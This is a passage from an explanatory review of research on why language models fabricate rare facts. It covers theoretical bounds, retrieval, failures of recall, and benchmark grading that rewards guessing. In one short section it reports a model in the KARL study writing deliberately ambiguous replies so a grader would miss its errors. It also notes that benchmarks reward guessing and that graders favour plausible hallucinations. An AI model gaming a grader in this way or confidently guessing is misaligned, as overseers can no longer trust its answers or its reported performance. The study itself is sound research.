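Now suppose the model replies "I don't know" to every question about an unknown birthday. It no longer fabricates. The judge accepts these replies, so accepted answers receive 100% of the model's probability but make up only 80% of replies in the training distribution. Miscalibration is 20 points, and the bound falls below zero. But miscalibration does not guarantee fewer fabrications. A model that answered "1 January" for every unknown birthday would be almost as miscalibrated and still nearly always wrong.

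If writers answered "I don't know" to half the questions about obscure people, a calibrated model would do the same and fabricate on about 10% of all questions instead of 20%. But documents rarely contain such admissions. Kalai and Vempala point out that a model is unlikely to break off a sentence with "never mind, I have no idea" when its training text has no such retractions.

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues also prove a version of the bound that uses the singleton rate. With N training examples and at least 99% probability,

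fabrication rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration,

in the case of birthdays. With 100 million examples and a singleton rate of 20%, a perfectly calibrated model must fabricate on at least about 18% of questions. The paper also shows that a training procedure exists that would produce a calibrated model with a rate of no more than about 20.1%, so the lower bound is close to the best possible. With only 10,000 examples, the third term alone is about 0.9, and the bound gives no useful information.

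### How well the bounds fit real models

The bounds assume that the training text is true and that its statements are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Real text contains errors, which would tend to raise the fabrication rate. The 2025 bound also assumes that users ask about each subject as often as the training text covers it. If they ask about obscure people more often than that, fabrication will be more common.

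The argument is weaker for facts that follow patterns. It fits birthdays and film directors better than nationalities, which are not arbitrary in this sense because they can often be guessed from people's names. Kalai and Vempala make the same point about people with predictable lunches.

It is reasonable to assume calibration because pretraining encourages it. If the answers above the threshold occur more often in the text than the model's probabilities imply, raising all those probabilities by the same factor would lower the training loss, so training tends to remove the mismatch. Kalai and colleagues also cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. This is only indirect support, because choosing among four given options is much simpler than recalling a date or a name.

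Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often facts appeared. They trained simple bigram models, which choose each item based only on the previous one, on 10,000 film records at a time. Each record listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of singletons rose from 0% to 100%, the rate of false records rose from about 0% to about 50%. The false-record rate did not reach 100%, which is consistent with the bound because miscalibration also rose.

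They also deliberately miscalibrated both the bigram models and language models fine-tuned on short biographies, by giving extra weight to a small part of the training data, sometimes as little as 5%. This reduced hallucination by up to 40% without lowering accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight settings they tested. The results support the predicted trade-off, but the exact relationship varied with the type of model and data. Bigram models can join the first half of one film's record to the second half of another's, an error that larger models make less often, and fine-tuning on biographies does not reproduce pretraining on trillions of tokens.

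Together, the document counts and the bounds explain well why k is low in the tail. The bounds also explain why a base model answers anyway, because it imitates text whose writers mostly knew their subject. They do not explain a high guess rate after post-training, because post-training can make a model abstain much more often than its training text would suggest. GPT-4, for example, replied "unsure" to most of the obscure film questions it could not answer. Kalai and colleagues describe hallucination as inevitable only for base models, and attribute its persistence to grading that gives no credit for abstaining.

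### Supplying the fact from outside

If models fail to learn rare facts because the facts appear too seldom in the training data, developers can supply them when someone asks a question. This method, called retrieval, searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant passages to the prompt. A single document may then be enough for the model to answer correctly, even if it might have needed hundreds to learn the fact in training.

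*When Not to Trust Language Models* tested this by adding one Wikipedia paragraph to each PopQA question. It compared two search methods, BM25 and Contriever. BM25 looks for passages that share words with the question. Contriever turns the question and passages into lists of numbers and compares them, so it can match different wordings. With Contriever, a GPT-Neo model with only 2.7 billion parameters beat unaided GPT-3 on the 4,000 least popular questions.

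Contriever corrected 17% of GPT-3's answers on PopQA but spoiled another 10% that GPT-3 had got right without help, for a net gain in accuracy of 7 percentage points. The retrieved paragraph contained the answer for 88% of the questions it corrected, but for only 14% of those it spoiled. Retrieval helped most with unpopular subjects, while GPT-3 did as well or better without it on popular ones.

The paper therefore proposes retrieving only when a subject's popularity falls below a threshold, which is set separately for each kind of relation. The best version brought GPT-3 to 46.5%, 5.3 points above any method that treated every question alike. It could also halve the cost of using GPT-3, because prompts without a retrieved passage are shorter. Small models gained little from the rule because they recalled so few facts that they needed retrieval for almost every question. Page views are precise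 enough for this rule, which only requires a rough division between familiar and unfamiliar subjects.

The search itself can fail on rare subjects. Kandpal and colleagues found that BM25 was somewhat less likely to find the right paragraph when a question had few relevant documents. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) finds that methods such as Contriever, which match texts by numerical similarity, have systematic trouble with rare subjects, and concludes that retrieval alone does not close the gap. For instance, such methods may match the common word "John" in a question about Pope John XIX and return a page about John X of Antioch.

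Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RPDR*, retrained Contriever to tell such names apart. They generated questions about rare subjects from Wikidata and used Contriever to turn each one into numbers. They kept the questions whose text a second model could reconstruct from those numbers, because they expected these to be the easiest to learn from. After retraining, the top ten passages contained an answer for 75% of PopQA's long-tail questions, compared with 52% for the original Contriever and 63% for BM25.

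Better search also made the model's answers more accurate. The table gives the percentage of PopQA questions that GPT-3.5 answered correctly. Zhang and colleagues call a subject long-tail if its popularity is 10 to 100, infrequent if it is 100 to 10,000, and frequent if it is more than 10,000.

| Method | Long-tail | Infrequent | Frequent | Gap between frequent and long-tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
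| Memory only | 22.7 | 36.4 | 50.3 | 27.6 |
| BM25 | 30.5 | 31.8 | 42.6 | 12.1 |
| Contriever | 29.7 | 41.5 | 52.7 | 23.0 |
| RPDR | 41.4 | 42.9 | 52.1 | 10.7 |

RPDR removed more than half of the popularity gap and slightly improved accuracy on frequent subjects. BM25 narrowed the gap by almost as much, but partly because it made GPT-3.5 less accurate on frequent subjects. On EntityQuestions, another question set built from Wikidata, RPDR reduced the gap from 16.2 points to 2.3. BM25 removed it entirely, with 35.9% of answers correct for long-tail subjects and 35.6% for frequent ones. Retrieval can therefore nearly eliminate the popularity gap, but most questions still don't get a correct answer.

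These gains may be smaller for questions that people write themselves. For the PopQA test, Zhang and colleagues removed PopQA's facts from their training questions, but they generated the remaining questions from Wikidata with templates, much as PopQA's creators did. RPDR also struggled with names that contain unusual characters or spellings, which accounted for 72% of the errors the researchers examined. Using BM25 for the questions that suited it raised the share of long-tail questions with an answer in the top ten passages to 79%.

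The success of retrieval also does not prove that the model never learned the facts, because a passage in the prompt would help just as much if the model had stored the fact but could not recall it. The tests also measure only k, so they do not show how retrieval changes the guess rate. Fan and colleagues came closer to measuring fabrication. They found that Claude Opus 4.5's rate of hallucinated claims halved with web search.

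## The view that rare facts are stored but cannot be recalled

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' errors come from facts they never stored ("empty shelves") or stored facts they fail to recall ("lost keys"). It concludes that the strongest models have stored nearly all the Wikipedia facts in its test, including the rare ones, and that most of these models' errors are failures of recall.

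### Right in one wording, wrong in another

Researchers had already found that models make errors on facts they seem to have learned. In *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024) wrote more than 30,000 prompts to ask for the same facts in different ways. They picked out facts that Llama 2 7B Chat, a small open model, got right in one wording and wrong in another. For example, the model correctly wrote "mathematics" when completing a sentence about Isaac Barrow's field of expertise, but when asked for his professional field, it replied that this was not clear from the biographical information provided.

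The model has 32 layers, each of which updates its internal representation of the text. Jiang and colleagues used a technique called the logit lens, which turns the representation at any layer into a ranking of possible next tokens. They looked for the layer at which the right token most often ranked first. At that layer, the right token ranked first in 78% of cases where the model went on to answer correctly and 31% of cases where it did not. So in most failures the right token never ranked first. In some, it ranked first for a few layers before later layers suppressed it.

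A single correct answer is weak proof that a model has stored a fact, because it may be a lucky guess.

### Separate tests for storage and recall

Calderon and colleagues wanted a test that would also work on commercial models, whose internal workings and training text are private. They sampled the opening paragraphs of 10,000 Wikipedia pages and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract facts and write questions about them. If a Google search showed that a question had more than one good answer, they discarded the fact it was about. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts with ten questions each. Two questions test storage, four test recall, and four are multiple-choice versions of the recall questions.

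One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money. To test storage, the researchers give a model the Wikipedia text up to the word "bassist" and ask it to continue. They also try the same text followed by a question about the bassist's name, because a model trained to answer questions may continue the passage in another reasonable way. To test recall, they ask four questions without the passage. Two ask who the bassist was, in different wordings, and two ask which band Paterson formed with the three musicians.

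Each model answers every question eight times, and Gemini 2.5 Pro grades the answers. A question's score is

correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers).

A model *encodes* a fact if it scores above 0.5 on at least one of the two storage questions. It *knows* the fact if it scores above 0.5 on all four recall questions. The researchers test recall with and without thinking, which is the text a model writes to work through a question before answering. They test storage only without thinking, so that the model is less likely to work out the answer from other facts.

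If a model can complete the passage with Paterson's name, the fact counts as direct recall when the model also answers all four recall questions without thinking, as recall with thinking when it can answer them all only with thinking, and as a recall failure when it cannot do so even then. If the model cannot complete the passage, the fact usually counts as an encoding failure. Occasionally such a model still answers all four questions with thinking, either because it inferred the answer or because the storage questions failed to detect something it had stored.

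The table shows the percentage of facts with each profile for four of the 13 models.

| Profile | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Recall failure | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Inference without encoding | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Encoding failure | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |

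GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded 95–98% of the facts. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall about 26% of all the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 about 34%. With thinking, these figures fell to 11% and 12%.

In the Gemma models, size helped with both storage and recall. The model with 27 billion parameters had encoded five times as many facts as the one with 1 billion, and it directly recalled 47% of the facts it had encoded, compared with 6% for the smaller model. This agrees with *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), which reports that factual recall scales with model size and with how often a topic appears. Calderon and colleagues conclude from the Gemma models that a larger model stores more facts but does not necessarily recall them better. Facts that a model had encoded but could not recall directly did rise from 13.5% of the total in the smaller model to 40%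 in the larger one, but the larger model also had far more encoded facts to recall.

### Popular and rare facts

Calderon and colleagues compared popular facts, taken from the 20% of pages with the most views, with rare facts, taken from the 20% with the fewest. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, a gap of 5 points. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular and 63.3% of the rare, a gap of about 21 points. In other leading models, the recall gap often exceeded 25 points.

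These figures imply that Gemini 3 Pro directly recalled about 84% of all the popular facts and 60% of all the rare ones. If it had encoded rare facts as often as popular ones but recalled the encoded ones no better, it would have directly recalled only 63% of the rare facts. By this measure, recall accounts for about 21 points of the 24-point gap between popular and rare facts, and storage for about 3.

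The recall gap was substantially larger than the encoding gap in 10 of the 13 models. The exceptions were the three smallest Gemma models, which had often failed to store the rare facts.

### How thinking recovers facts

Thinking helped most with rare facts. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of encoded facts by 20 points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones, which narrowed the gap from about 21 points to 12.5. Across models trained to think, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had encoded but could not recall directly.

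Thinking could have done this just by making the answers more varied, so that at least one of the eight was more likely to be right. But the models trained to think also gave the correct answer more consistently, which variety alone would not produce. The Gemma 3 models had no such training and thought only because they were prompted to. When they thought, those with 4 billion parameters or more were right at least once on more questions but consistently right on fewer.

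Calderon and colleagues believe that thinking mainly helps models reach stored facts, because it recovered at most about 20% of the facts that a model had not encoded. That is suggestive, but facts that a model cannot complete even with the original passage are probably harder in every way. Thinking would then help less with them even if it did not work by reaching stored facts.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, investigated why thinking helps with questions that need no chain of deductions. They used EntityQuestions and SimpleQA-Verified, a set of 1,000 short factual questions. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy was still higher than with no reasoning, at 26.2% instead of 20.6% on SimpleQA-Verified and 55.4% instead of 45.7% on EntityQuestions. The extra tokens apparently give the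 model room for more calculation, even if they contain no information. But on SimpleQA-Verified, filler longer than about 2,000 tokens made the results worse, and filler never helped as much as real reasoning.

The facts that a model writes while it reasons also help. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, but got it right when it reasoned and listed the kings in order. Gekhman and colleagues then turned reasoning off and put the listed facts in the prompt, after removing any that gave away the answer. The model was right again, but it failed when they replaced the facts with filler of the same length. Relevant facts also helped more than filler across both sets of questions. They may work much like the Wikipedia passage in WikiProfile, by giving the model a context in which the answer is more probable. The kings example is partly inference, though,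 because the model could count through the list.

Models may not yet make full use of reasoning to recall facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models with and without an instruction to think step by step. It concludes that, by default, the models do not reason as well as they can when recalling facts, and that reinforcement learning can improve this reasoning.

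### Whether completing a passage proves storage

A model may be able to complete a passage without having stored the fact, because the passage can contain clues. Calderon and colleagues had Gemini reject facts that were easy to guess, but an example in their instructions shows how hard this is. In the example, the passage says that people associate a banned American football tackle with the player Roy Williams, and the model has to give the press's name for the ban, "The Roy Williams Rule". A model could guess this from the passage and then fail the same question without it, so it would seem to have stored the fact but failed to recall it. The example is not in the benchmark, but similar facts may have passed the filter.

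Gemma 3 1B encoded only 14% of the facts, so a weak model cannot infer the answer from most of the passages. A stronger model can use much more general knowledge to interpret the clues. Testing models on events from after their training ended would show how often they can infer the answer from context alone.

The scoring rule also exaggerates the difference between storage and recall, because a model needs to pass only one of two storage questions but all four recall questions. Suppose the passage makes no difference to a model, which has a 96% chance of passing any question about a popular fact and an 89% chance for a rare one, and suppose its results are independent. It would be scored as encoding 99.8% of the popular facts and 98.8% of the rare ones, but as recalling only 85% and 63%. The popularity gap would be 1 point for encoding and 22 for recall, not far from Gemini 3 Pro's 5 and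 21. Real results are not independent, because a model that passes one question about a fact is more likely to pass the others, so the rule probably explains only part of the gap. A fairer test would compare one question asked after the passage with the same question asked alone.

Many recall failures also involve only the reverse questions, such as which band Paterson formed. GPT-5 answered both questions about the later-named entity correctly for 83% of the facts it had encoded, and both reverse questions for 74%. The larger models failed only the reverse questions for 40–50% of the facts they did not know. The storage questions never test whether a model can produce the band's name, because the name is already in the passage.

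Calderon and colleagues argue that models store the link in both directions, because reverse questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form. But when "Love and Money" is one of the options, a model can check who its bassist was, which requires only the direct link. Some apparent recall failures may therefore occur because the model never stored the reverse link.

### How exposure affects recall

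These results conflict less with the exposure view than they seem to. Kandpal and colleagues measured accuracy, which is low both when a model has not stored a fact and when it has stored the fact but cannot recall it. Training on a fact more often could improve both storage and recall, for instance by exposing the model to the fact in more wordings and contexts.

For *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented 150 facts, such as a cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each. With repeated exposure, the models learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it. When training continued on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the original facts collapsed, while their ability to confirm them declined more gradually. This could be one reason models struggle to recall rare facts, which their training text seldom repeats.

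Davidson and colleagues found the same stages in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash when they asked the models about events from 2002 to 2024. The questions covered share-index closing prices, which get a great deal of coverage, basketball scores, which get less, and winning lottery numbers, which get very little. For the events with the least coverage, the models could neither give the right value nor confirm it. With more coverage they could confirm it but not produce it, and with even more they could do both. They did not reach this last stage for lottery numbers from any year. Confirming a value is easier than completing a passage, so this does not directly test Calderon and colleagues' measure of storage. But it suggests that a lost key may often be a fact the model has seen too few times to produce unaided.

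How much each explanation matters probably depends on the size of the model and the rarity of the fact. Gemma 3 27B had not encoded 23% of WikiProfile's facts and the 1-billion-parameter version had not encoded 85%, so smaller models still lack many facts. For the largest models, failed recall seems to be the bigger problem with facts from Wikipedia, although the scoring rule makes its exact share uncertain.

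Wikipedia covers only part of the long tail, and developers are likely to include it in their training text, so even a page with few views may have influenced a model more than an obscure document elsewhere on the web. With thinking, GPT-5 recalled about 84% of WikiProfile's facts but answered only 39% of the questions in *AA-Omniscience* correctly, though those questions may also be harder for other reasons. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) covers rarer facts, collected from text that training-data filters normally discard. Kalai and Vempala's argument from singletons still applies to arbitrary facts that appear nowhere in the training text.

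### From failed recall to a false answer

A model that fails to recall a fact can still decline to answer, but WikiProfile does not measure how often this happens. It prompts models to respond only with the answer, and its scores exclude replies such as "I don't know". A model that replies "I don't know" seven times and answers once therefore scores 1 and passes the question if that answer is correct, or scores 0 and fails if it is wrong.

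Calderon and colleagues report that fewer than 5% of responses were abstentions, partial answers or other output that could not be graded. Nearly all the failures were therefore wrong answers, but the instructions discouraged abstention. A model that was free to decline could guess much less often.

Jiang and colleagues sorted about 200 of Llama 2's errors on known facts by hand. About 53% named a wrong entity, 19% expressed uncertainty, and 28% were irrelevant, so in this model failed recall led to a specific false answer only about half the time. The share of wrong entities was between 52% and 55% at all four levels of popularity, which suggests that rarity did not make the model more likely to invent an answer when recall failed. With only about 50 errors at each level, however, they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

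More recent models also give false answers despite having the relevant knowledge. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, each question about two scientists gives a description that fits both, then a fact that rules one out. The eight model configurations chose the wrong scientist in 2.5% to 37% of cases when they saw only the candidates' names. Many of these errors occurred even though the model had correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts. But the models had to choose one of the two scientists, so these rates measure how often they misapplied their knowledge, not how often they would have answered if they could have declined.

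Thinking should reduce fabrication if it raises accuracy without changing how often the model guesses when it lacks the answer. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro imply that it could recall about 60% of the rare facts without thinking and up to 79% with it. If these percentages were the share of questions it could answer, and it guessed on all the rest, fabrications would fall from 40 per 100 questions to 21. If it guessed on only 20% of the rest, they would fall from 8 to about 4.

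Thinking can also introduce false facts. Gekhman and colleagues checked the facts in Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning against web searches. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41% of the final answers were correct when all the facts in the reasoning were true, compared with 26% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71% and 32%. Much of this difference probably arises because hard questions lead to errors in both the reasoning and the answer. When the researchers simulated choosing only reasoning with true facts for each question, accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified rose from 27.9% to 31.3%. About two-thirds of that gain came from choosing reasoning that stated any facts, true or false.

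Thinking before every answer also takes a lot of computation. Calderon and colleagues point out that a model could avoid much of this computation by thinking only when it detects that direct recall is not enough. Abstaining at the right times would require a similar ability.

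## The view that grading teaches models to guess

In the second half of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues argue that models often guess instead of answering "I don't know" because the tests developers use to compare them reward guessing. They compare the models to students who never leave an exam question blank, because a blank is sure to earn no points. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) later published a peer-reviewed version of the argument in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

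### Why a guess always pays

Most tests use binary grading, which gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. For example, a blind guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point. Search does not remove the incentive, because guessing still scores better than abstaining when the search finds nothing useful.

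In OpenAI's summary of the paper, Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The guess rate, g, was about 99% for o4-mini and 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it fabricated almost three times as often.

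### The confidence threshold

Taking points away for wrong answers changes the best strategy. Suppose a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1, and abstaining still scores zero. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

The expected score for answering is positive only when the model's confidence, p, exceeds t. If t is 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points.

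| Confidence (p) | Expected score with binary grading | Expected score with a penalty of 3 | Better choice with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/365 | 0.003 | −2.99 | Abstain |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | Abstain |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | Either |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | Answer |

Kalai and colleagues suggest thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, for which the formula gives penalties of 1, 3 and 9. Their 2025 text prints 2 for the middle penalty, which corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds. Exams such as India's JEE and, formerly, the American SAT have long used such penalties.

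The newer part of the proposal is to state the threshold in every prompt. A single model could then do best at all thresholds by answering freely when t is low and cautiously when it is high. If the threshold is hidden, a developer has to choose between a model that suits lenient graders and one that suits strict ones. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests commercial systems that answer from a customer's documents, using a penalty of 4 and therefore a threshold of 0.8. It deliberately hides both from the systems to measure how they behave as sold.

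### Why the harm is greatest for rare facts

Binary grading rewards answering at every level of confidence, but how often those answers are fabricated depends on p. If a model is 90% confident, ten answers include about nine correct ones and one fabrication. If it is 2% confident, it produces 49 fabrications for each correct answer. A model that always answers therefore fabricates most about rare facts, where k is lowest. Grading can explain why g is high for all facts, while too little exposure and failed recall can explain why k is low for rare ones.

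However, grading rewards guessing least on the rarest facts. A model that guesses at 1,000 unknown birthdays gets fewer than three right on average. If a guess has probability p of being correct, any penalty for wrong answers above p/(1 − p) points makes guessing lower the expected score. For a birthday, that threshold is only 1/364 of a point, so developers could discourage blind guesses without agreeing on an exact penalty. Half-familiar facts require a larger penalty, since a model that is 40% confident gains from guessing unless the penalty exceeds two-thirds of a point. If grading does lead models to guess blindly, the likely reason is that a general habit of answering raises their scores, since the blind guesses themselves add so little.

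### What the main benchmarks reward

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks in mid-2025 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Eight of the benchmarks came from two leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard. The other two were SWE-bench, which tests models on real software problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions from dozens of fields.

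The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades responses to real users' requests from 1 to 10. The grader is instructed to give 3 or 4 to a response that does not help the user in a meaningful way, and 5 or 6 to a fair response with problems such as hallucinations. Answering "I don't know" may therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

Humanity's Last Exam also asks models how confident they are, and Scale Labs reports a calibration error beside each model's accuracy. Kalai and colleagues argue that this does not measure fabrication, because a model that always answered wrongly and stated 0% confidence would have no calibration error. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports a similar result from one experiment, in which a model trained with a log-loss reward ended up with a calibration error of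 0.5% and an accuracy of zero.

Most of the ten benchmarks test mathematics, programming, reasoning or following instructions, and few of their questions concern obscure entities. Grading on these benchmarks can explain fabrication about rare facts only if a habit of always answering carries over from one kind of task to another. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) argues that it does, and cites a finding that links training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to hallucination when models use software tools. The finding is suggestive, but using tools is a different task from recalling a rare fact, such as an obscure person's birthplace.

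Scoring has changed little on the older benchmarks. *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, from September 2026, found that MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K still gave no credit for abstaining. Tests of agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, have a similar problem. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that in AgentBench's database tasks, an agent that correctly guesses a missing record number gets the same score as one that checked. In WebArena, which tests agents on websites, checking can make an agent fail the task because it uses up a limited number of steps.

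The clearest change is in the Intelligence Index, a widely used composite ranking from Artificial Analysis, the company behind AA-Omniscience. In November 2025 the index combined ten evaluations, none of which tested for hallucination. By September 2026 it gave 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to the non-hallucination rate, which is 1 − g. The version of the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* in use in November 2026 lists the same weights.

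These weights are enough to discourage wild guesses on AA-Omniscience. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and 18 wrongly, and abstains on 42. It answered 18 of the 60 questions it didn't get right, so its guess rate is 30%. Accuracy adds 4 points to its index score and non-hallucination adds 3.5, for a total of 7.5. If the model instead guesses on ten of the questions it had declined, the total falls to about 7.0 if two guesses are right and rises to about 7.9 if eight are. This model would break even on guesses with a little over a 50% chance of being right.

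The same index gives another 10% of its weight to HLE-Diamond, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam. Half of HLE-Diamond's 1,000 questions test knowledge, and a wrong answer is still penalized no more than an abstention. Developers who want a high score on the index therefore have reason to encourage guessing on HLE-Diamond and discourage it on the other knowledge test.

Some specialised tests go further in discouraging guesses. Harvey LAB-AA, a legal test that Artificial Analysis runs outside its index, gives a model no credit for a task if its work contains any material hallucination. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about patient records, accepts two kinds of "indeterminate" as correct verdicts. It separately counts how often a model gives a definite verdict when it should abstain and how often it abstains when the records support an answer.

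Both counts are necessary because a test can also reward models for declining to answer. In Artificial Analysis's ranking by hallucination rate, a model with only a billion parameters came first, at 1%. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their main score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones. A model that declined every question would have ranked fourth of 36. Kalai and colleagues welcome hallucination tests but doubt that a few of them can outweigh the many benchmarks that reward guessing.

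### Whether models can apply a threshold

A penalty helps only if a model can estimate its own chance of being right and act on the estimate. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested this on 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from different stages of post-training. The models answered 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and PopQA under a stated scoring rule. At a threshold of 0.75, all 12 scored worse than a model that always abstained would have.

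Moon then added a line telling the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain". Average abstention at the same threshold rose from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points. The models were responding to the explicit option to abstain, and the threshold had almost no effect.

Poor self-knowledge cannot be the whole reason. In another test, Moon told the models the probability that a proposed answer was correct and asked whether to give it or abstain. They averaged 0.037 on a measure where ignoring the threshold would score 0 and following the rule exactly would score 1. These are small models, and larger ones may do better. Moon reports that the four frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' 2026 study abstained more as the threshold rose, though at thresholds of 0.75 and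 0.9 they too scored worse than they would have by always abstaining.

A separate program could apply the threshold instead. Moon took each model's estimate of the probability that its own answer was true, corrected the estimates using questions with known answers, and kept only the answers whose corrected estimates were above the threshold. This method did better than the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 0.5 when the correction came from the same set of questions. The method did worse than that line at 0.75 when Moon took the correction from TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, which has many obscure subjects. So an estimate that works on one set of questions may fail on another.

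Kalai and colleagues reply that recognising ignorance can be easier than having knowledge. In their example, a small model that knows no Māori can simply decline a question in the language, whereas a model that knows some Māori has to judge whether it knows enough to answer. This suggests that models can more easily decline questions about completely unknown names than about half-familiar ones.

### When a best guess is useful

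People sometimes want an answer even if it is probably wrong. Jackson and colleagues accept this for programming, where an attempt that might not work can still be useful. A programmer can run the code and see whether it fails. Someone who asks for the birthplace of an obscure poet can't check the answer that quickly, and the more obscure the poet, the harder it is to find a source.

Kalai and colleagues' proposal lets a test or a user set the confidence threshold t to zero to ask for a best guess, which amounts to binary grading, or set it high where a mistake would do serious harm. They acknowledge that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error causes, which varies too much between uses for a general test to capture.

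A model can also give a less precise answer instead of abstaining. "Sometime in autumn" would have been a correct reply about Adam Kalai's birthday, and more helpful than "I don't know", but it would get no credit on a test that requires an exact date. It also has no obvious place in Kalai and colleagues' own scheme of right, wrong and "I don't know", which they describe as incomplete.

### Rewards that are not benchmarks

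Benchmarks measure finished models, while the reward used in post-training often comes from people or other models and may already penalise some errors. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that preference training reduces hallucinations, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. A grader has a good chance of recognising these well-known falsehoods, but can't tell a false birthplace for an obscure poet from a true one without looking it up.

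Graders may also favour confident, fluent answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that reward models pick up this preference from the people whose choices they learn to predict. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) tested how well language models grade medical answers against written criteria. With a general set of criteria and the hallucinations that were easiest to detect, the model Qwen3-14B scored the correct answer higher in 68% of pairs and the hallucinated one higher in 16%. With the hardest hallucinations, it scored the correct answer higher in 26% of pairs and the hallucinated one higher in 47%. A reward from such a grader would discourage obvious fabrications but encourage plausible ones. Graders may make similar mistakes on rare facts, though the study did not test these separately.

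Penalizing errors does not solve this if the model can confuse the grader. *KARL* (2026), which trains models to abstain, found that when a language model graded replies as correct, incorrect or abstaining, the model being trained began to write ambiguous replies. The grader could count such a reply as correct if it contained the right answer and as an abstention if it did not, so the model escaped the penalty. The researchers fixed this by searching for phrases such as "I don't know" to identify abstentions and sending only the rest of the replies to the grader.

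Some training uses a binary reward, as Olmo 3's does for mathematics answers. How this affects a model's answers about rare facts depends partly on whether the training includes questions about such facts.

### Whether developers follow the scores

A change to a benchmark affects a model only if the model's developer trains for the new score or uses it to decide which version to release. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* distinguishes these two routes. A benchmark can influence which finished version is released even if none of its questions appear in training. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change the tests that already dominate leaderboards instead of adding new ones that developers can ignore.

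However, developers do not simply maximise accuracy. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini although it scored two points lower than o4-mini on SimpleQA. In the tests by Bang and colleagues, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B refused far more questions than OpenAI's GPT-4o did, even though both companies faced much the same leaderboards. Accuracy-based grading may push every developer's models towards guessing, but such large differences between models must come from something else, such as the developers' training data, their instructions to graders, or how much they value caution.

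## The view that post-training seldom samples rare knowledge

A reward that penalises every fabrication will still do little to stop a model fabricating rare facts if post-training rarely includes questions about them. Badhe and colleagues say in their survey that the small datasets used to train reward models are heavily skewed towards common facts. A model could then invent an answer to every question about obscure poets and still earn almost the highest possible reward. When a question about a rare fact does come up, the usual reinforcement learning methods may not change the model at all.

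### How little a rare fabrication costs

Let m be the share of training prompts that ask for rare facts the model does not have, and let c be the reward it loses by fabricating on one of them instead of abstaining. A model that fabricates on all of them, and is otherwise perfect, lowers its average reward by

m × c.

If m is 0.1% and c is 1 point, the loss is 0.001 points. The standard error of an average over n prompts is the standard deviation of the individual rewards divided by √n. If that standard deviation is 0.5, two standard errors shrink to 0.001 only when

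n = (2 × 0.5 / 0.001)² = 1,000,000.

A developer would need about a million scored prompts to notice the loss in the average, even if they knew exactly what the average should have been. Olmo 3 Think's reinforcement learning used about a tenth as many.

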